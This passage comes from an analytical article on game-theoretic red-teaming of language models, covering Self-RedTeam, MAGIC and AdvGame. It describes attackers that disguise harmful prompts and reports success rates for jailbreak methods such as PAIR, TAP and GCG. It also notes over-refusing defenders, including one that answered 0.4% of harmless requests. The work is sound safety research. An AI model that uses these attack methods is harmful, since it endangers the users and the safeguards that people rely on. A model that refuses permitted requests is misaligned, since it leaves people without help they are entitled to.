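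These tests measured exploitability only within the six or seven strategies in each pool. They show that RWPS can find a good equilibrium of a small table with few simulations, but not how the resulting defence would fare against an attack outside the pool. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the payoffs differed by less than the random noise in the simulations, so the choice of which cells to simulate hardly mattered.

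### What an analyst can certify

In 240 runs on invented games, the tightest of the four bounds was typically 2.3 times the true exploitability, while the 2τ bound was 11.4 times as large. The tighter bounds contain the difference between the estimated and true payoffs, and an analyst who knew that difference wouldn't need an estimate. Lanier and colleagues explain that the bounds contain this difference, but later, in their conclusion, they incorrectly write that the bounds "need no access to the true payoffs".

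The paper does give a bound that an analyst can compute, but it is much looser. The bound assumes that every unmeasured alternative earns the maximum possible payoff, and it adds a margin for noise. With four simulations per cell, the bound on exploitability was about 0.94 in the hidden-quality games, where the true figure was under 0.04. On Blotto, the bound was about 0.52 and the true figure was 0.06.

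Most of the gap comes from noise, so more simulations of the same cells would narrow it. For the 80 cells that matter in a hidden-quality game, a guarantee of 0.1 takes about 8,000 simulations and a guarantee of 0.05 about 33,000. Measuring all 441 cells four times each takes 1,764. Finding a good strategy therefore takes far fewer simulations than proving that it is good, and even the proof would cover only the strategies in the pools.

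### Games with a short description

Some games have trillions of strategies but a simple rule for their payoffs. In a *security game*, a defender divides limited resources among many targets, and an attacker picks one target. The auditor with 100 systems is playing a security game if the developer breaks the rules in at most one of them. The developer then cares only about the chance that the auditor inspects that system, so 100 inspection probabilities are all that matter about a mixture of 17 trillion plans.

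The 100 probabilities can take any values from 0 to 1 that add up to 10. To turn them into inspections, the auditor lays 100 segments end to end on a line, each as long as one system's probability. The auditor then marks a random point in the first unit of the line and nine more points at intervals of one unit, and inspects the ten systems whose segments contain a mark. A segment of length 0.3 contains a mark 30% of the time, and no segment can contain two.

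If the auditor announces its policy first, it can find the best one by solving 101 linear programs, one for the case where the developer complies and one for each system where it could violate. Each program has only 100 variables, the inspection probabilities of the systems. Suppose the developer gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one. To deter violations, the auditor must then inspect each system with a 10% chance, and ten audits are just enough. If the developer loses only 4 when detected, the chance must be 20%, which requires twenty audits.

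The shortcut depends on the auditor being able to combine inspections freely. Suppose instead that each visit covers a fixed group of three systems. To know whether ten visits can cover 30 systems with certainty, the auditor has to find out whether ten of the groups together contain every system exactly once. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, even though the game's description is short.

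### Colonel Blotto

In a Colonel Blotto game, both sides divide a budget among several battlefields, and each side's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs on each battlefield. Similarly, an auditor could divide inspection hours among AI systems while a developer divides its efforts to hide problems among the same systems. Each side has about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 soldiers among ten battlefields.

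Best responses are still easy to compute. Given the opponent's mixture, we can work out what each number of soldiers would earn on each battlefield. We then find the most that each total from 0 to 100 soldiers can earn on the first battlefield, then on the first two, and so on, using each set of results to compute the next. This takes on the order of a few hundred thousand operations, so double oracle can use an exact oracle here.

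Because the payoffs add up across battlefields, the players' expected payoffs depend only on the probability that each player places each number of soldiers on each battlefield. We can represent a mixed strategy as a flow through a network, where each path from start to finish is one way to divide the soldiers. The network in this example has about 41,000 links, and one number for each link replaces the 4.3 trillion probabilities. Researchers have used such representations to solve zero-sum Blotto games in time polynomial in the numbers of soldiers and battlefields.

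In *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, a preprint dated 6 October, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) study games in which the two sides' payoffs aren't opposite. They prove that finding an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as a power of the size of the game, is PPAD-complete with just two battlefields. The result holds even if a player's payoff on each battlefield never falls when that player sends more soldiers, never rises when the opponent does, and changes at most three times as the player's own number increases.

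The proof takes an ordinary two-player game that is known to be hard and turns each row into a way of dividing m − 1 soldiers between two battlefields. A player has only m choices, because every soldier not sent to the first battlefield goes to the second. Suppose one column of the original game gives the row player payoffs of 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. This is the sum of a rising sequence (0, 1, 1, 1, 2) and a falling one (0, 0, 0, −1, −1). The first battlefield gives the rising part, and the second gives the falling part, which increases with the number of soldiers sent to the second battlefield. Extra terms make each battlefield's payoff fall when the opponent sends more soldiers there, and these terms add up to a constant across the two battlefields.

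The problem is therefore hard because the players' interests are not exactly opposed. The trillions of possible divisions are not the cause, since the hard games have no more strategies than the ordinary games they came from. With more than two battlefields, the problem stays hard even if each payoff changes only once as a player's own number increases and once as the opponent's does.

Pollatos and Kontogiannis also show that the game is easier to solve when its rank is fixed. Their algorithm then finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the budgets, the number of battlefields and 1/ε. When they calculate the rank, they ignore any part of the summed payoffs that depends on only one player's choice, as in the rank-1 version of the audit example, and they don't need to list the strategies. In an audit, each system where the two sides' stakes don't follow the same pattern as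 in the others will usually add to the rank, so the algorithm is most useful when there are few such systems.

These shortcuts work because the payoffs add up across systems or battlefields. A red team that writes prompts can't use these shortcuts, because the effect of a prompt isn't the sum of the effects of its tokens. It has to find its best responses by search or training.

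## What have red-teaming studies of language models computed?

Several research groups have modeled red-teaming as a game and trained language models to play it. An attacker model writes a prompt, a defender model answers it, and a judge model scores the reply. There are too many possible prompts and replies to list, so the attacker and defender improve through reinforcement learning. The four studies below all present an equilibrium as the goal of training, but they mostly report a different quantity, which is how often attacks succeed against the trained defender.

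### A game between populations of models

The earliest study, *Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses methods closest to those in the previous section. One or more red-team models converse with a blue-team model for up to three turns. A cost model scores each blue-team reply, positive if harmful and negative if harmless.

Each strategy in this game is a whole model. The solver is a version of PSRO that adds a newly trained model to each side's list of strategies in every round. Training includes a measure of variety so that new attackers don't all exploit the same weakness. Both sides started from the same small model, with three billion parameters.

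Of the four studies, only this one reports exploitability as a main result. Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. Ma and colleagues define it as the sum of the players' regrets, so with one attacker and one defender, the larger regret after the last round is between 0.4 and 0.8. They don't scale the payoffs to between 0 and 1, so this figure can't be compared with the values of ε in earlier sections.

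The formula also requires each side's true best response, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how these were found. If they came from the same kind of training as the other models, 0.8 is only a lower bound, because training may have missed a better attacker. The decline is still informative, because whatever method was used found large gains at the start and much smaller ones later.

### One model on both sides

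Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, replaced the populations with a single model that plays both roles under different instructions. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Both roles can reason privately before they write.

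A judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Let h be the reward for avoiding harm and f the reward for refusing at the right times. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| harmless refusal | h + f | h − f |
| harmless answer | h − f | h + f |
| harmful answer | −h − f | −h + f |

The attacker receives the negative of each entry, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The game includes harmless prompts because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. Two further rewards aren't zero-sum. Both roles earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns another if the rewritten prompt stays harmful when its seed was harmful, or harmless when its seed was harmless.

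Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a copy of that Llama without its safety training. They drew 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and sent half of them to the defender unchanged. In the main version, they also included ordinary training on harmless conversations to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

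### Why a defender at equilibrium would be safe

The paper's theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In the idealised game, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one between 0 and 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal never scores below 0. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the score to −1.
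2. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is −1.
3. A defender who refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

The attacker never has to send the dangerous prompt. The argument works because it could.

The proof is valid for the game it describes, but a trained model may not satisfy its conditions. One condition is that every prompt has a safe reply. A chatbot can usually meet this condition by refusing, but under the payoffs used in training, refusing a harmless prompt earns h − f, which is negative if f is larger than h.

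Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards in the theory as limits on the allowed strategies. For example, the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts. They say the theorem still "applies verbatim", but its proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything and the attacker being able to switch to always sending the same prompt, and the limits seem to exclude both switches. The proof could probably be repaired by letting each side change its behaviour on one kind of prompt at a time, but it would then require a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

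The theorem's guarantee also depends on the judge, because "safe" means that the judge scores the reply as safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium may still produce it. Judges do seem to differ. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 86% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts according to the judge in this study, and to about 70% in two later studies that used other judges, though other details of the tests may also have differed. To check for overfitting to one judge, Liu and colleagues trained with a second judge and scored some tests with others. The improvements remained, which is good evidence against such overfitting, although several judges could miss the same kinds of harm.

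The proof also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt. In training, the attacker only rewrites seeds into single messages, and a penalty keeps its writing close to that of the original model, so the defender trains only against messages of this kind. When Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 88% before training.

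Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The attacker and defender share one set of weights, so any change to the weights changes both, and training could get stuck at a point where two separate models would still improve.

### Why ask for subgame perfection?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that a Nash equilibrium then guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

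Suppose there are two prompts. The best reply to the first scores 0.2 and the best reply to the second scores 0.8, while an unsafe reply to either scores −1. The attacker, who wants a low score, sends the first prompt, and the defender gives the best reply, which scores 0.2. Suppose also that the defender would answer the second prompt unsafely 30% of the time. Its average score on that prompt would be 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26, so the attacker has no reason to switch. The defender has no reason to improve either, because the second prompt never arrives. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet anyone who sent the second prompt would often get an unsafe reply.

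Wen and colleagues therefore ask for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves, here after the attacker has sent a particular prompt. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies are an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach, so the defender must give a best reply to every prompt. By the best-response condition, choosing randomly among replies is optimal only if each reply that might be chosen earns the maximum payoff. A refusal earns at least 0, so every reply the defender might give is safe.

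This is a stronger guarantee in general, but it adds nothing under the payoffs in the table above if the best reply to every prompt earns h + f. If the defender sometimes answered a prompt badly, its average payoff on that prompt would fall below h + f and the attacker would switch to that prompt, so an ordinary Nash equilibrium already rules out unsafe replies. Subgame perfection matters when the best reply earns more on some prompts than on others, as in the example with two prompts.

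In the filter example, the defender has to randomise because it chooses a filter without seeing the attack. A chatbot, however, reads the prompt before it answers. If the prompt contains everything the defender needs to know, backward induction solves the game by finding the best reply to each prompt and then the prompt that is worst for the defender. Neither player needs a mixed strategy, and the hardness results for Nash equilibria don't apply. But there are far too many prompts to go through, so the attacker's role in training is to find the ones that the defender most needs to practise on.

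MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull a single model's weights in conflicting directions. An ordinary model often refused to write attacks, so the attacker first learned from examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then took turns training, each learning while the other was held fixed. The payoffs were zero-sum apart from a format reward for the attacker. The defenders were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

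### The case against a zero-sum game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also train two separate models, but they reject the zero-sum form. In a zero-sum game, any failure by the defender is a success for the attacker, even if the defender was only confused into replying with gibberish. Paulus and colleagues expect the attacker to learn this easier strategy instead of finding prompts that obtain harmful help. The defender would then get little practice against such prompts.

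Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a goal of its own:

| Seed | The defender earns more for | The attacker earns more if the defender |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | steering to safe, related information | does what the seed asks |
| harmless | doing what the seed asks | steers away from the request |

Gibberish is now bad for both sides. The attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful.

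The zero-sum form still has advantages. It prepares the defender for an attacker who is satisfied with any failure, and some real attackers may only want to make a system useless. It also gives the attacker a reason to find every weakness. In a Nash equilibrium of AdvGame, the defender could answer some prompts with gibberish because AdvGame's attacker wouldn't send them. A subgame perfect equilibrium would rule this out, because it requires a best reply to every prompt, whatever the attacker wants. Subgame perfection is therefore more useful in AdvGame than in the zero-sum game it was proposed for.

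The main experiments don't show how much changing the payoffs helps by itself, because the AdvGame variant most similar to Self-RedTeam differs from it both in the payoffs and in using separate models. The argument about gibberish is plausible, but testing it directly would mean changing the attacker's payoffs and nothing else.

AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons. The attacker writes two versions of each seed. The defender gives two replies to each version that keeps the seed's meaning, and the judge picks the better reply. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models compare two replies more reliably than they score one. In their tests, scoring each reply separately led to less safe and less capable defenders.

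They also claim that AdvGame has a unique Nash equilibrium. Both models pay a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model they started as. If reply y to prompt x is worth R(x, y), the defender's best strategy is then to use it with probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model. This gives one best strategy for the defender. The attacker's best strategy against it is unique for the same reason.

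However, this argument assumes that the prompt determines the value of a reply. In AdvGame the value also depends on the seed, which the defender doesn't see. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each kind of seed, so the argument for uniqueness fails. A check that rewritten prompts keep the seed's meaning should make such cases rarer. MAGIC's training has a similar gap, because its refusal reward also depends on the hidden seed. A prompt that could come from either kind of seed doesn't start a subgame of its own, so subgame perfection doesn't guarantee a best reply to it.

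The formula also means that a defender at equilibrium isn't perfectly safe, since any reply the original model might give keeps some probability. The effect should be small. AdvGame sets β to 0.1, so if a safe reply is worth 1 more than an unsafe one, training multiplies the odds of the unsafe reply by e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If a defender still fails on 10% of attacks, the penalty is unlikely to be the reason.

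### More robust, and sometimes more cautious

All three later methods made models harder to attack. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, Self-RedTeam lowered the rate of harmful replies from 74% to 37% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 68% to 21% for Llama. MAGIC lowered it from 70% to 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and AdvGame from 70% to about 9%. Different judges scored MAGIC and AdvGame, so these figures don't establish which of the two is better.

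Self-RedTeam provides some evidence that the defender needs an opponent that learns. After self-play, a 14-billion-parameter defender failed on 37% of the disguised prompts, compared with 51% when it was trained on a fixed set of attacks with the same conversation data mixed in. Learning on both sides also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. AdvGame's defender was also safer when its attacker kept learning.

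MAGIC's results are less clear. On a sample of its benchmarks, Wen and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions:

| Qwen2.5-7B defender | Harmful replies to disguised harmful prompts | Answers to disguised harmless prompts | Answers to plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| trained without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| trained against a fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
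| full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender from the full game was the least robust of the three trained defenders on this benchmark, but it best preserved the model's overall willingness to answer harmless prompts. A defender trained without an attacker seems to have learned to refuse anything that looks disguised.

Attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of unnecessary refusals. AdvGame's version of Llama gave harmful replies to 6% of the disguised harmful prompts, down from 59%, but it also answered just 70% of the disguised harmless ones, down from 99%. Liu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which another defence, LLM-LAT, made Llama almost perfectly harmless but reduced the share of plain harmless requests that Llama answered from 92% to 0.4%.

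### Did training reach an equilibrium?

A defender can become much more robust without being near an equilibrium. To measure how close it is, researchers could freeze the defender, train a new attacker against it for a long time, and compare the new attacker's payoff with the old one's. The difference is a lower bound on the attacker's regret. They could then bound the defender's regret by freezing the attacker and training a new defender. None of the three later studies reports such a test among its main results. Like the solver–auditor experiment, they measure the results of training, not whether either side could still improve.

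The safety theorems in the Self-RedTeam and MAGIC studies provide a rough test of whether the trained models are at equilibrium. According to the theorems, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, so a defender that answers many prompts unsafely isn't at equilibrium. After training, the 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model still failed on 37% of the disguised harmful prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter MAGIC model on 20%. Each study scored its model with the same judge it used in training, so a disagreement between judges can't explain these failures. These models therefore aren't at the equilibria in the theorems, unless the prompts they failed on were ones their attackers weren't allowed to write.

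The rate of harmless replies from Liu and colleagues' defender settled near 100% during training, which they take as a sign that the defender was approaching the safe region the theory predicts. But the defender trained on fixed attacks also reached a nearly perfect score, which they attribute to overfitting. We would expect a high score against familiar attacks whether a defender was approaching the safe region or overfitting.

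Wen and colleagues conclude that the game in MAGIC reached an equilibrium because it became harder for attackers to improve as training went on. They tested this by playing attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training against each other on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This test can show that no saved attacker does better than the latest one, but there could be a better attacker that nobody saved, and an attacker that had simply stopped learning would produce the same pattern. In a separate test on HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that explores new strategies as it goes, succeeded 55% of the time against the trained defender, down from 75% against the original model. An attacker therefore still has plenty of room to improve.

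AdvGame comes closest to a real test, because Paulus and colleagues attacked their frozen defenders with several methods and also with AdvGame's own attacker. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise readable prompts over and over. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to find strings that often look like nonsense. The success rates against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench were:

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker, ten tries |
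|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

Neither PAIR nor TAP did better against the AdvGame defender than the attacker trained alongside it. This is weak evidence that the attacker was close to a best response among readable prompts. The evidence is weak because PAIR and TAP ran with default settings, the methods make different numbers of attempts, and the test covers only harmful requests. The test also doesn't measure the defender's regret.

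GCG succeeded more than twice as often as AdvGame's attacker. Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker close to readable text, and they recommend a separate filter for unreadable attacks. Still, because the attacker couldn't reach every prompt in training, the defender is much weaker against attacks it never faced, and it does no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG.

There is also no general reason to expect the last model from such training to be at an equilibrium. The guarantee for multiplicative weights, for instance, covers only the *average* of the strategies played. *Red Teaming Game* keeps a mixture of models, which fits that theory, but Self-RedTeam and MAGIC keep a single defender. AdvGame keeps a running average of the defender's weights, which makes training steadier, but a model with averaged weights doesn't behave like a random choice among the original models.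 A single defender may also forget how to handle old attacks while it learns to handle new ones.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on AdvGame because its attacker is already a separate model. Researchers could hold the defender fixed, keep training the attacker for as long again, and measure how far the attacker's success rate rises above 11.3%.
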